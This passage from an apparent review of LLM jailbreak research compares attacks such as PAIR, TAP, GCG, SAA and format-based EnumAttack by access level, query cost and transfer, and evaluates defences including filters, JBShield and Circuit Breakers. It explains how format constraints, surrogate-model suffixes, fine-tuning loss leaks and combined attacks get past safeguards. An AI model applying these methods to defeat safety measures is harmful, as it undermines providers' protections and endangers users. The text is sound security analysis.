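A helper can also plan a conversation that moves towards the harmful request over several turns, as in ActorBreaker. The target's earlier replies stay in its context, unlike failed attempts in PAIR, and can make the next step seem natural. Xu and colleagues suggest that these attacks work because safety training consists mostly of short, single-turn exchanges. ActorBreaker succeeded on 53.0% of requests to OpenAI's o1-mini and 35.5% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 16.5% and 14.0% for PAIR.

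Some surveys record these jobs separately. *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, by Zhou, Sun and Meng, lists 43 attack methods and notes whether each uses a language model to generate prompts, evaluate them or both. Eighteen methods use a model only as a generator, one uses it only as an evaluator, and nine use it as both. The survey also distinguishes attacks that query the target once from those that work in rounds or in parallel. The classification would list "LLM" as the assistance for both MasterKey and PAIR, but the survey lists MasterKey as a one-shot attack that uses a generator, and PAIR as an iterative and parallel attack that uses a generator and an evaluator.

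### Why the query counts are not a ranking

A table by Shuoming Zhang and colleagues lists about 10,000 queries for SAA, 2,000 for GCG, 20 for PAIR and TAP, and one for EnumAttack and DictAttack. They use these counts to argue that the last two, which are format attacks, are far more efficient, but the counts don't all measure the same thing.

GCG's count depends on what qualifies as a query. Chao and colleagues count every suffix the search tests, about 256,000 per request.

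PAIR's count omits its failures. On GPT-4, its successful searches took an average of 23.7 queries, but 52% of requests never produced a jailbreak. If each of those used the full 90 queries, PAIR averaged

$$0.48 \times 23.7 + 0.52 \times 90 \approx 58$$

queries per request, or about 121 for every request it managed to jailbreak. The same calculation for Llama 2, where only 4% of requests succeeded, gives about 2,200. PAIR would still need far fewer queries than GCG by Chao and colleagues' count, but "about 20" describes only the cases in which it worked.

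The query counts also leave out queries to the helper. TAP's evaluator screens out some prompts before they reach the target, which lowers the reported count, but the attack still has to generate and evaluate those prompts. DictAttack uses a language model to prepare its material before sending its single query to the target. On the other hand, an attacker may be able to spread the compute used to find a GCG suffix over many requests, because one suffix can work on all of them.

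The risk that a provider notices the queries also varies. GCG's queries can run on the attacker's own machine, where no company can monitor them. PAIR may send dozens of failed prompts to a commercial service, and Luo and Han note that providers can apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations. The format attacks avoid repeated violations by using a single query, but they work only where the attacker controls the output format.

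Success rates are just as hard to compare across papers. On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94% of requests in tests by TAP's developers, 36% in tests by Luo and Han, and 24.4% in tests by Shuoming Zhang and colleagues. The tests used different judges and sets of requests, so the lower rates don't show that GPT-4o became safer.

Luo and Han made a fairer comparison by allowing every attack that uses a helper model 80 queries per request. They also sent each request unchanged 80 times. They counted an attack as successful on a request if any attempt succeeded. The table includes ReNeLLM, the most successful of these attacks. It uses a language model to rewrite a request and place it inside another task.

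| Target | Plain request, repeated | TAP | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 75% | 91% |
| Llama 2 | 9% | 34% | 81% |
| Llama 3 | 27% | 33% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 78% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 36% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 17% | 12% |

On Vicuna, repeating the plain request worked better than both attacks. TAP's success rate averaged 45.5% across the six models, only 8.7 percentage points more than plain repetition, although the gap was much wider on GPT-4o and Llama 2. A strong attack didn't require a helper model. SeqBreak, which disguises the request with templates, averaged 92.5% with 36 queries and reached 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.

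### When feedback stops helping

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage of attacks that learn from the target's replies over attacks that ignore them depends on the target. They used an automated system to turn published papers into working code for 30 attacks, then ran the attacks on ten models with the same harmful requests and the same GPT-4o judge. When they matched the original papers' test conditions, the reproduced success rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, though that average could hide larger errors in opposite directions.

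Six of the attacks, including PAIR and TAP, revise their prompts using the target's replies. Five others generate independent variants. The results for two OpenAI models were:

| Search method | GPT-4 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the target's replies | 71.5% | 26.8% |
| Generates independent variants | 45.0% | 50.9% |

Fang and colleagues argue that feedback helps only if the target's refusals are informative or the attacker can search along the boundary between refusal and compliance. If a service gives the same stock refusal to every failed prompt, PAIR's history contains the attacker's own prompts, identical replies and scores of zero. The attacker can't tell whether its last revision brought it closer to success. Similarly, TAP can't identify the best prompts if every answer gets the lowest score. Both methods may keep revising a bad idea, while generating independent variants at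 least tests different ones.

This could well happen, given that about 94% of GPT-4o's replies to undisguised harmful requests were stock refusals. But the reversal on GPT-5.1 is weak evidence for the explanation, because the two groups of attacks also differ in how they present the request. Three of the five sampling attacks disguise the text, whereas five of the six feedback attacks use a context such as role-play or a story, which GPT-5.1 may simply be better at resisting.

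Two variants of one attack, JAIL-CON, also account for much of the sampling group's lead. They succeeded on 94% and 90% of requests to GPT-5.1. If both belong to the sampling group and its score is a simple average, the other three attacks averaged about 24%, slightly below the feedback group. The safer conclusion is that success against one model doesn't predict success against another. TAP, for example, did well on older models but failed completely on GPT-5.1.

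Automated search may have even less to learn from when it targets stronger models. Luo and Han left the most advanced proprietary models out of their main tests because attacks on them had success rates near zero in pilot runs. Still, the red-team study of Claude Fable 5 found that sustained automated attacks could break it.

### People against automated attacks

Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with ten of the most popular templates from a website where people shared jailbreaks. The templates succeeded on an average of 3% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 48% for PAIR. On Gemini Pro, the figures were 17% and 73%.

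The researchers warn that the comparison may be unfair to PAIR because they picked human-written templates already known to work. But the scoring favours PAIR. The templates' score is an average over all ten, while PAIR could try up to 90 prompts on each request and needed only one success. The templates were also fixed, whereas a person could have changed them after a refusal. The result therefore compares old prompts with an active search, and is weak evidence of how a skilled person would do.

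FAR.AI's tests come closer to measuring expertise, because the tester and the random program drew from the same techniques. The tester's variants did far better than the program's, but the program didn't learn from its results, so a better automated search might have narrowed the gap.

Many successful attacks combine human ideas with automated writing. Xu and colleagues class ReNeLLM as a strategy-based attack, meaning that it relies mainly on a manipulation designed by people, even though a language model does the rewriting. It had the highest average success rate of the 13 attacks they tested across ten models, at 66.6%, compared with 50.2% for PAIR. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 79.5% and 14.0%. But ReNeLLM's results varied greatly when the researchers repeated it on the same request, so one successful prompt doesn't reliably predict whether the next will succeed.

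### What a single label hides

PAIR runs without human intervention, but people wrote the instructions its attacker model follows. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), which proposes a simpler attack, calls those instructions highly sophisticated and complex.

 

The labels of other attacks in the classification also leave out human help. LLM-Fuzzer is labeled "LLM" and SAA is labeled "none", although both use templates that people wrote. Xu and colleagues deal with this by recording what an attack requires separately from whether people or an algorithm designed its strategy. They describe DrAttack as needing a language model to carry out a strategy that people devised.

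The timing of the help matters as well. A provider could notice PAIR's series of related prompts and interrupt the attack, but it has no chance to observe MasterKey's training or DictAttack's preparation. Recording the starting material, the helper's job and the timing separately would give entries like these:

| Attack | Current label | What people supply | What a helper model does | When the helper works |
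|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJP | Human | The whole prompt | Nothing | – |
| SAA | None | A template | Nothing | – |
| LLM-Fuzzer | LLM | Starting templates | Varies the templates | During the attack |
| PAIR | LLM | Instructions for the attacker model | Writes prompts and judges answers | During the attack |
| TAP | LLM | Instructions for the attacker model | Writes and prunes prompts, judges answers | During the attack |
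| DictAttack | LLM | The method for splitting the request | Supplies harmless words | Before the attack |

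## Access to the model: white-box, black-box and the levels between

PAIR needs a helper model partly because its target returns only text, and something has to read that text and decide what to try next. GCG and SAA don't need a helper because they get numbers from the model that show whether a change to the prompt helped. The information an attacker can see therefore limits the kinds of attack they can build, and the labels "white-box" and "black-box" cover only the two ends of the range of access.

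### What each level reveals

| Level | What the attacker can see or change | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | The whole network, and how small changes to the input would affect its scores | Gradient-guided search (GCG), retraining, direct changes to the logits (EnDec) |
| Activations | The intermediate values behind each prediction | Finding and altering the directions linked to harm or refusal |
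| Log-probabilities | Scores for some or all of the possible next tokens | Trial-and-error search guided by a number (SAA) |
| Fine-tuning loss | How far the model is from producing a chosen reply | The same kind of search, with noisier numbers |
| Text replies | The reply alone | Hand-written prompts, translation and encoding, PAIR |

An attacker who has the model's weights also has every other level of access, and can give the model inputs that can't be typed as text. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Unlike tokens, embeddings can vary continuously, which makes them much easier to optimize. In *JailBound*, Fazong Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimized embeddings on an open-weight model and then converted the results into ordinary text. In one test, the conversion lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 37.1% to 30.3%, so sending the attack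 as text lost some of the advantage of white-box access.

An attacker with access to a model's activations can intervene between the prompt and the logits. *JBShield* intervenes there to make replies safer, and an attacker could presumably do the same to make them less safe. A survey by Xiaodong Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, mentions attacks that move a request away from the model's refusal direction.

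Log-probabilities reveal less, but they show progress that isn't visible in the text. Suppose a new suffix raises the probability that a reply opens with "Sure" from 0.0001 to 0.001. An attacker who sees only text will almost certainly get a refusal with either suffix and learn nothing. The log-probability rises from −9.2 to −6.9, so an attacker who can see it knows to keep the new suffix.

Researchers disagree about whether access to a model's logits or confidence scores counts as white-box access. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, defines black-box access to include a classifier's confidence scores, much as NIST's definition does. Luo and Han treat logits as internals that a black-box attacker can't see. Xiaodong Wu and colleagues call logit access "partial internal access" but classify the attacks that use it as white-box.

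*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) offers a more useful division, based on what the attacker learns about the loss. White-box attacks use the loss and its gradients, grey-box attacks use log-probabilities, and black-box attacks use only text. These levels match differences in how an attacker can search for a working prompt.

### Reading the loss from a fine-tuning service

Several companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without seeing its weights. The customer uploads pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and the service trains a version of the model on them. Google's service also reported the training loss at each step, which Labunets and colleagues used to attack Google's Gemini models.

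For an input $x$ and a desired output $y$, the loss is roughly $-\log P(y \mid x)$, which is the quantity GCG tries to minimize. Training would normally change the model and spoil the next measurement. With weights $\theta$ and a learning rate $\eta$, a simple training step is

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta)$$

If the attacker runs a training job with a learning rate $\eta$ close to zero, the weights barely change, so the service reports how likely the original model was to produce the chosen output.

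The service also shuffled the training examples, so the losses for different candidate prompts came back in an unknown order. The researchers designed a training set that let them recover the order approximately, and checked the result against a slower method that was provably correct. The losses were noisy but good enough to guide a search. On a standard benchmark, the resulting attacks succeeded 65% to 82% of the time, depending on the Gemini model.

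These were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, such as an email or a code comment, to make the model follow them. The same search could look for a jailbreak, but the training file would have to pair harmful requests with compliant replies, which the provider could screen for. The success rates therefore show that the loss is informative, but they don't show that jailbreaks through this route would work equally well.

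Labunets and colleagues reported their findings to Google in November 2024. In April 2025, Google blocked very small learning rates and required at least four examples in each batch, so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single input. These limits can also inconvenience developers with legitimate reasons to use those settings.

A fine-tuning service may also let a customer train away a model's refusals. This attack depends on control over training. The customer can change the model's parameters without reading them, and may know almost nothing about its internals. Xiaodong Wu and colleagues still classify fine-tuning attacks as the most invasive kind of white-box attack, because they require access to the model's parameters.

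### Building an attack on one model and using it on another

An attacker who can't see inside a closed model can build an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on the closed one. This is called transfer, and the model used to build the attack is called the surrogate. For GCG, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to find a suffix, which can then be sent to the closed model in an ordinary prompt.

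Building a GCG suffix requires white-box access but using one does not, so saying that GCG "needs white-box access" is ambiguous. The requirements for using a suffix matter when deciding whether a closed service is exposed to GCG, and those for building one matter when estimating the attacker's skill and equipment.

Some researchers make the distinction explicit. Luo and Han call GCG and similar attacks "white-box transferable" and test their prompts on models they treat as black boxes. Zhou and colleagues list AutoDAN twice in their survey, once for the original white-box version, which refines its prompts over several rounds and attacks open models, and once for the black-box transfer version, which needs only one query and can also attack closed models.

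The surrogate can itself be a closed model. Log-probabilities weren't available for Claude 3 Sonnet, so Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with prompts transferred from GPT-4 Turbo and succeeded on all 50 requests. An attacker can also transfer a prompt built without any white-box access, such as one generated by PAIR.

An attack transfers this way only if it produces an input the attacker can send to another model. EnDec produces no such input, because it changes logits inside one running copy of a model. An attacker could still copy the harmful text the model generates into a prompt for another model, roughly as ChainEnumAttack uses a weaker model's answers against a stronger one.

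### How well transfer works

Luo and Han's tests include GCG and SAA prompts, each with a budget of 15 queries per request. The table compares them with sending the plain request 15 times.

| Target | Plain request | GCG | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 7% | 42% | 2% |
| Llama 3 | 22% | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 15% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 2% | 44% |

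Compared with the plain request, GCG raised the success rate a great deal on GPT-3.5 but by only eight percentage points on GPT-4o, and it did slightly worse on Claude Sonnet 4. SAA did badly on Llama 2 and GPT-4o, although Andriushchenko and colleagues had reached 100% on both by adapting the attack to each model and running the search on it. The two papers used different requests and judges, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. SAA's 44% on Claude Sonnet 4 may be due more to its hand-written template than to the suffix.

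*TAO-Attack* (2026) found a similar pattern with an improved version of GCG. A suffix built on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. GPT-3.5 may be unusually easy to attack with suffixes built on Vicuna, because Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues suggested this when their original GCG suffixes transferred well to OpenAI's models.

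Readable prompts seem to transfer better than near-gibberish strings. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) built prompts on Qwen3-8B and reused the successful ones on two closed reasoning models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GCG's near-gibberish strings had success rates of 2.0% and 2.7%, while the readable prompts from AutoDAN reached 16.0% and 14.7%, and those from PAIR reached 18.7% and 27.3%. The paper's own method, AGR, reached 64.0% and 71.3%, so transfer to closed models can still work well. However, the comparison favours AGR because it was designed for reasoning models and the older methods were not adapted to them.

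*JailBound* allows a more direct comparison between attacks built on the target model and attacks transferred from another. Fazong Wu and colleagues ran two searches on each open model, and separately transferred prompts to those models from Qwen2.5-14B. The "High-Value" search looks for inputs that score well and whose scores stay stable when the input changes slightly. The "Safety-Sensitivity" search looks for inputs whose scores change sharply. The starting prompts in the table are jailbreak prompts that a fine-tuned model wrote before either search began.

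| Target | Starting prompts | High-Value, built on target | High-Value, transferred | Safety-Sensitivity, built on target | Safety-Sensitivity, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 61.2% | 34.1% | 46.8% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.8% | 57.8% | 31.5% | 43.4% | 52.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.1% | 50.1% | 35.7% | 34.9% | 53.1% |

The High-Value prompts lost much of their strength in transfer, as one might expect if the search had fitted them closely to one model. The Safety-Sensitivity prompts built on the surrogate did better than those built on the target. This is hard to explain, and Fazong Wu and colleagues don't offer a tested cause. The paper also uses a separate metric for transfer, so small differences between the columns may not mean much. Still, the strongest attack on the surrogate isn't always the best to transfer.

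Averaged over the two searches, the same transferred prompts succeeded on 20.8% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include any success the starting prompts would have had without optimization, which was already 19% to 24% on the three open models above, so the surrogate's gradients probably account for only part of the success. The closed services may also have blocked some prompts with guardrails, but the researchers didn't measure that effect separately.

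Transfer also depends on the choice of surrogate. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks developed on stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, while attacks developed on weaker models often failed on the largest. This suggests that large open models make better surrogates for closed frontier models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that an AutoDAN prompt built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 also drew an unsafe answer from the 125-million-parameter OPT-125m. However, OPT-125m has had no safety training, so the prompt had no refusal to overcome.

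A small surrogate model may not help an attacker. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model to build images meant to jailbreak larger models. The paper's attack succeeded on 26% of requests to GPT-5, compared with 24% without an attack, and on 20% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 30% without an attack. The researchers attribute the poor results to the difference in size, though they lacked the computing power to test a surrogate as large as the targets.

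None of these tests includes the newest closed models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For the closed models of 2024 and 2025, the results range from no benefit to success on about 70% of requests. Saying that an attack "can transfer" therefore conveys little without the surrogate, the target and the success rate for plain requests.

### What the later table left out

*JBShield* and the later structured-output paper by Shuoming Zhang and colleagues record access differently. The earlier table has one column for white-box access and another for black-box attacks, and it allows entries other than yes and no. The later table has a single column with two possible values. Three attacks lost information in the change:

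| Attack | Earlier table, white-box access | Earlier table, black-box attack | Later table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | Transfer | White-box |
| SAA | Log-probabilities | Transfer | White-box |
| AutoDAN | Log-probabilities | Transfer | White-box |

The later table no longer shows that SAA and AutoDAN can work without gradients, or that an attacker can use GCG, SAA and AutoDAN against a model whose internals they can't see. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues retain part of the first point in their text, where they write that GCG and SAA need "white-box or logit access".

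The loss matters more because the later table gives the same label to EnDec and JailMine, which need access to the target model itself. A company that keeps its weights private and offers no control over logits blocks the direct form of EnDec but remains exposed to a GCG suffix built on another model.

The earlier "Transfer" entry for SAA leaves out its direct use against closed services that return log-probabilities, which is how Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues classify SAA as both white-box and grey-box, which fits better.

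SAA and AutoDAN also differ in which log-probabilities they need, although they share the entry "Log-probabilities". SAA needs the log-probability of one word at the start of the reply, which a service may provide if the word is among the most probable tokens. The fitness score that guides the search in *AutoDAN* (2023) depends on the probability of an entire target response, as *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026) explains. A service usually won't provide this probability if it lists only the most likely tokens for the reply it actually wrote. The white-box label is therefore more reasonable for AutoDAN than for SAA, even though neither attack needs gradients.

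### Knowing a model and controlling its replies

White-box access usually means that the attacker can both see the model's internals and control how it generates text. Attackers often have both abilities because anyone who runs an open-weight model does, but it is possible to have one without the other. NIST treats an attacker's knowledge and capabilities as separate categories. A presentation by NIST's Apostol Vassilev lists control of the model, the training data or the source code under capabilities, along with the ability to send queries.

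Prefilling shows why the distinction matters for jailbreaks, because it requires control of the start of the reply but no gradients or log-probabilities. Anyone running an open-weight model has that control, but a closed service may not offer it. Andriushchenko and colleagues listed the Claude models at their lowest level of access, tokens only, yet most of these models were still open to a prefill attack because Anthropic's interface allowed prefilling at the time.

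The following cases separate knowledge of the internals from control over the reply:

| Attacker | Knowledge of internals | Control over the reply | Attack this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor to a closed chatbot | None | None | Base64, PAIR |
| Developer using a service that reveals log-probabilities | Partial | Little or none | SAA |
| Developer using a service that enforces a chosen format | None | Partial | EnumAttack |
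| Visitor to a chatbot that runs a known open-weight model | Full | None | GCG, built on a downloaded copy |
| Person running an open-weight model | Full | Full | EnDec, JailMine |

An ordinary visitor to a website could send a GCG suffix but couldn't run EnumAttack, even though GCG is the more demanding attack on a single scale from black-box to white-box.

Control can also produce knowledge. Some services offer a setting called logit bias, which lets a developer add a chosen amount to a token's logit. If a service lists only its 20 most probable tokens, a rare token's log-probability stays hidden. But if the bias also affects the listed probabilities, an attacker can raise the token until it appears on the list. At a temperature of 1, adding $b$ to the logit of a token with probability $p$ changes its probability to

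$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{b}}{1-p+p\,e^{b}}$$

For example, a bias of 10 raises a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.69. Anyone who knows $b$ and sees $p'$ can calculate the original $p$. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models relied on logit bias and stopped working when OpenAI prevented the setting from affecting the reported log-probabilities. Developers could still use it to influence the reply, but not to measure hidden scores.

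### Access depends on the deployment

The same attack can need different access on different services. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran SAA's search on Llama 2 with full access and on GPT-4o with only log-probabilities, while the prompt template alone was enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their table therefore lists access by model, whereas the classification lists it by attack. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues attacked open-weight models through ordinary programming interfaces and described this as black-box access, although the weights were available to download.

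Providers decide what their services reveal partly for business reasons. When Labunets and colleagues compared services in January 2025, Cohere and GooseAI returned log-probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, OpenAI returned the top 20, and some other providers returned none. SAA's search could therefore run directly on one service and not on another, even if both used the same model. Providers can also change the access they offer, as OpenAI did with logit bias and Google with its fine-tuning settings, so a label for a closed service needs a date.

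Releasing a model's weights can also help attackers who only have access to the model through a product. Suppose the travel website runs an unmodified open-weight model and only lets visitors type questions. A visitor can download the same model, use its gradients to search for a suffix, and paste the result into the website's text box. The surrogate and the target have identical weights, so the attack doesn't have to transfer to a different network. The attack may still fail, because the visitor doesn't know the website's system prompt and a guardrail may block the request. If the operator has fine-tuned the model, the downloaded copy is only an approximation.

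The website's operator can hide log-probabilities and refuse prefills, but can't hide weights that are already public, and the model's developer can't recall downloaded copies. If large open models are better surrogates, as *ContextualJailbreak* suggests, releasing a stronger one may also help attackers build prompts for closed models, even if the access rules for those models haven't changed.

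## Which defences cover which channel

Some defences limit access to the model, for example by hiding log-probabilities or refusing prefills. Others check the prompt or the reply, monitor the model's internal states, or change its training. An attack's channel, input or output, helps predict which defences will fail, because a defence can't catch an attack that bypasses the place it checks. The channel is less useful for predicting which will succeed, because a defence can check the right place and still not recognize the attack.

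The table shows what each defence could cover, judging only by where it acts.

| Defence | Where it acts | Input attacks | Output attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the prompt | Before the model runs | Can catch them | Misses them if the prompt is harmless |
| Check of the format rules | Before the model runs | No effect | Can catch format attacks |
| JBShield | On the activations at the end of the prompt | Can catch them | Misses them if the prompt is harmless |
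| Circuit Breakers | On the internal states throughout the reply | Can weaken them | Can weaken them |
| Deeper safety training | On the logits throughout the reply | Can weaken them | Can weaken them, but can't restore a token the format forbids |
| Filter on the reply | While the model writes, or afterwards | Can catch them | Can catch them |
| Withdrawing an interface feature | On the service | No effect | Prevents attacks that need the feature |

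### Filters on the prompt and the format

If an input filter blocks a share $d$ of an attack's attempts, and the blocked attempts were no more likely to succeed than the rest, the attack success rate (ASR) falls to

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{guarded}} = (1-d)\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{unguarded}}$$

For example, a filter that blocks 90% of attempts would lower an ASR of 80% to 8%.

A filter that checks the right channel can still miss many attacks, because how much it blocks depends on what it is designed to detect. Shenyi Zhang and colleagues compared several detectors. One, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, caught nearly all the Zulu prompts and many of the GCG suffixes, but almost none of the hand-written jailbreaks, which read like ordinary English. Llama Guard, which checks for harmful content, caught some prompts of every kind but usually did worst on translated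 and encoded requests.

Prompt filters can still seriously hinder attacks. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues found that one such filter cut the success rates of PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo on GPT-4o by about three quarters or more.

EnumAttack puts its harmful request in the output format, so a prompt filter finds nothing harmful. When the researchers ran Llama Guard on the format rules instead, EnumAttack's average attack success rate fell from 95.8% to 7.9% across three models and five benchmarks. That is lower than the average of about 21% for plain requests to the same models without the check.

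The check worked so well because EnumAttack states the harmful request in full. Attacks that split the request between the prompt and the format mostly got past the filters, even when a filter examined both parts together. Knowing the channel told the defender which text to check, but the filter still had to detect the harmful request from its separate parts.

### JBShield and the moment it checks

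JBShield monitors the model's internal states, but only before the model has written anything. It compares the activations at the last token of the prompt with two directions, one linked to harm ($v_t$) and one linked to compliance ($v_j$). It flags a prompt as a jailbreak only if both comparisons exceed a threshold:

$$\cos\left(e(x)-\bar{e}_{\text{benign}},\, v_t\right) \ge T_t \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\left(e(x)-\bar{e}_{\text{harmful}},\, v_j\right) \ge T_j$$

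Here $e(x)$ is the activation for the prompt, and the two $\bar{e}$ terms are the average activations for known harmless prompts and for plain harmful ones. The cosine is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. Requiring both conditions separates a jailbreak from a plain harmful request, which the model would probably refuse on its own.

JBShield then changes the activations $H$ of a flagged prompt, at one layer for each direction:

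$$\hat{H}^{(t)} = H^{(t)} + \delta_t v_t, \qquad \hat{H}^{(j)} = H^{(j)} - \delta_j v_j$$

The amounts $\delta_t$ and $\delta_j$ come from the average differences between the kinds of prompt. The aim is for the model to write its own safe answer, so the system doesn't need to substitute a stock refusal.

Shenyi Zhang and colleagues report that JBShield reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2% across nine attacks and five models. The attacks were hand-written prompts (IJP), GCG, SAA, AutoDAN, PAIR, DrAttack, Puzzler, Zulu and Base64. All nine are input attacks, so the result doesn't show whether JBShield works against output-channel attacks.

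This result is also limited to attacks the defender has already seen. For each attack, the researchers calibrated JBShield with 30 of its jailbreak prompts, 30 plain harmful prompts and 30 harmless ones. Using so little data should make JBShield quick to adapt to a new attack, but some attacks needed most of these examples. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, detection accuracy was 0.55 with ten examples of each kind, barely better than guessing, and rose to 0.84 with 30.

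JBShield's advantage over other detectors is harder to judge. Several of the other detectors have a listed accuracy of zero, but the test sets were meant to be half harmless, so even a detector that never flagged anything should have an accuracy of 0.50. The figures listed for these detectors look like the share of jailbreaks caught, which would be a different measure from the one used for JBShield.

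Shuoming Zhang and colleagues later tested JBShield on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with attacks through both channels. JBShield cut the ASR of DrAttack from 65.9% to zero and of the hand-written prompts from 48.9% to under 1%, but it had no effect on EnumAttack.

This is because JBShield checks before the format forces the harmful text into the reply. Monitoring activations could still work against output attacks if the monitor kept checking as the model generated its reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* found signs of harm partway through replies, so such a monitor would probably have something to detect.

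Neither paper tests JBShield against prefills or direct changes to the logits. The lack of a logit test might not matter, because someone who can change a model's logits usually runs the model and can switch JBShield off.

### The Circuit Breakers experiment

Circuit Breakers is a training method that redirects a model's internal states when they start to represent harmful content. It acts throughout the reply, so in principle it covers both channels.

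Shuoming Zhang and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers on Llama-3-8B because they had no leading commercial model with this defence. They compared the standard instruction-tuned version with a public version also trained with Circuit Breakers. They gave each model the first 50 AdvBench requests and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. They used AutoDAN-Turbo as the prompt attack, EnumAttack as the format attack, and a combined attack with AutoDAN-Turbo's prompt and EnumAttack's format.

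| Attack | ASR on the standard model | ASR with Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo (prompt) | 82% | 6% |
| EnumAttack (format) | 84% | 32% |
| DictAttack (prompt and format) | 24% | 14% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo and EnumAttack combined | 94% | 78% |

Circuit Breakers stopped almost all attempts using the prompt attack and more than half of those using the format attack, possibly because a format can forbid the token that ends a reply. A model that might otherwise stop when it starts on harmful content then has to keep writing, and the defence can only make the rest of the text worse.

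Under Circuit Breakers, the format attack succeeded 32% of the time alone and 78% of the time when combined with the prompt attack. Combining them should have added little if both relied on the same weakness, so the prompt and the format must each contribute something the other lacks.

The two attacks don't behave like separate chances of success, either. If they did, the probability that at least one worked would be

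$$1-(1-0.06)(1-0.32) \approx 0.36$$

The combined attack succeeded more than twice as often as that. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN-Turbo's prompt prevents the harmful internal state from forming, so there is nothing to redirect, and the format then commits the model to a harmful answer. Their explanation is plausible, but they judged only the answers and didn't measure the model's internal states. They call the two weaknesses independent, though "partly independent" seems more accurate. A defence against one attack leaves much of the other intact, but each attack makes the other more effective.

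Fifty requests are enough to make the main difference convincing. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 65% to 87% for the combined attack and 21% to 46% for the format attack alone. The drop for DictAttack is five requests, which is too small a change to say much about with this sample.

The experiment used only one small model, Llama-3-8B, which often couldn't reassemble DictAttack's divided request even without the defence. We therefore can't tell whether Circuit Breakers would stop DictAttack on a more capable model. A larger model might represent harm more clearly, which would help the defence, or continue more fluently from forced text, which would help the attacker. The experiment also covers only one defence and one pair of attacks, with no filters added.

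The researchers also checked whether the defence interfered with ordinary use of structured output. They gave both models 50 harmless formats at each of four levels of difficulty and counted the replies that fitted the format:

| Difficulty | Standard model | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 84% | 84% |
| Easy | 76% | 74% |
| Medium | 84% | 84% |
| Hard | 48% | 54% |

The paper describes the models as within two percentage points of each other, but at the hardest level the defended model is six points ahead. That is only three formats out of 50, so it may well be chance. The check shows no sign that the defence made the model worse, but a reply can fit a format perfectly and still contain the wrong information. The check also wouldn't reveal whether the model had started refusing harmless questions in ordinary chat.

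### What safety training can and can't reach

Deeper safety training also works on both channels. Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 extra training to address an output weakness, and it also helped, though less, against GCG suffixes, which are an input attack.

Training that raises the logit of a refusal token has no effect if the output format forbids that token. Training can still make safe text more likely among the tokens the format permits, and safe continuations remained likely for Phi-3.5-MoE under EnumAttack.

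Shuoming Zhang and colleagues also propose changing the decoding software. A service could reserve a refusal token, or a hidden warning token, that no output format can forbid, so that a safety-trained model could still refuse or signal a problem. They also suggest recording which tokens the format forced and which the model chose, so that a later check could tell them apart. They give no test results for these proposals. Always allowing a refusal would also cause problems for software that expects data in a fixed format, unless the service reported refusals separately.

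### Classifiers on requests and replies

A filter on the model's reply is the defence that depends least on the attack's channel. It checks the reply for harmful content, so the same check applies whether the attacker used a role-play story, a prefill or a requested format. Harmful content is harder to detect if the reply is in a cipher.

An output filter also needs to avoid blocking legitimate material. A harmful answer may look exactly like an entry in a safety researcher's records, and a filter that has only the finished text can't always tell them apart. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues add that output filters are slow and expensive, and claim that major services often leave them out for these reasons.

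That is no longer a safe assumption about leading models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with safety classifiers that check requests and run while the model generates its response. When a classifier declines a request, the service reports the refusal in a field separate from the reply's text. A format constraint that forbids refusal tokens applies to the text, so it should not block this signal, at least when the classifier recognizes the harm.

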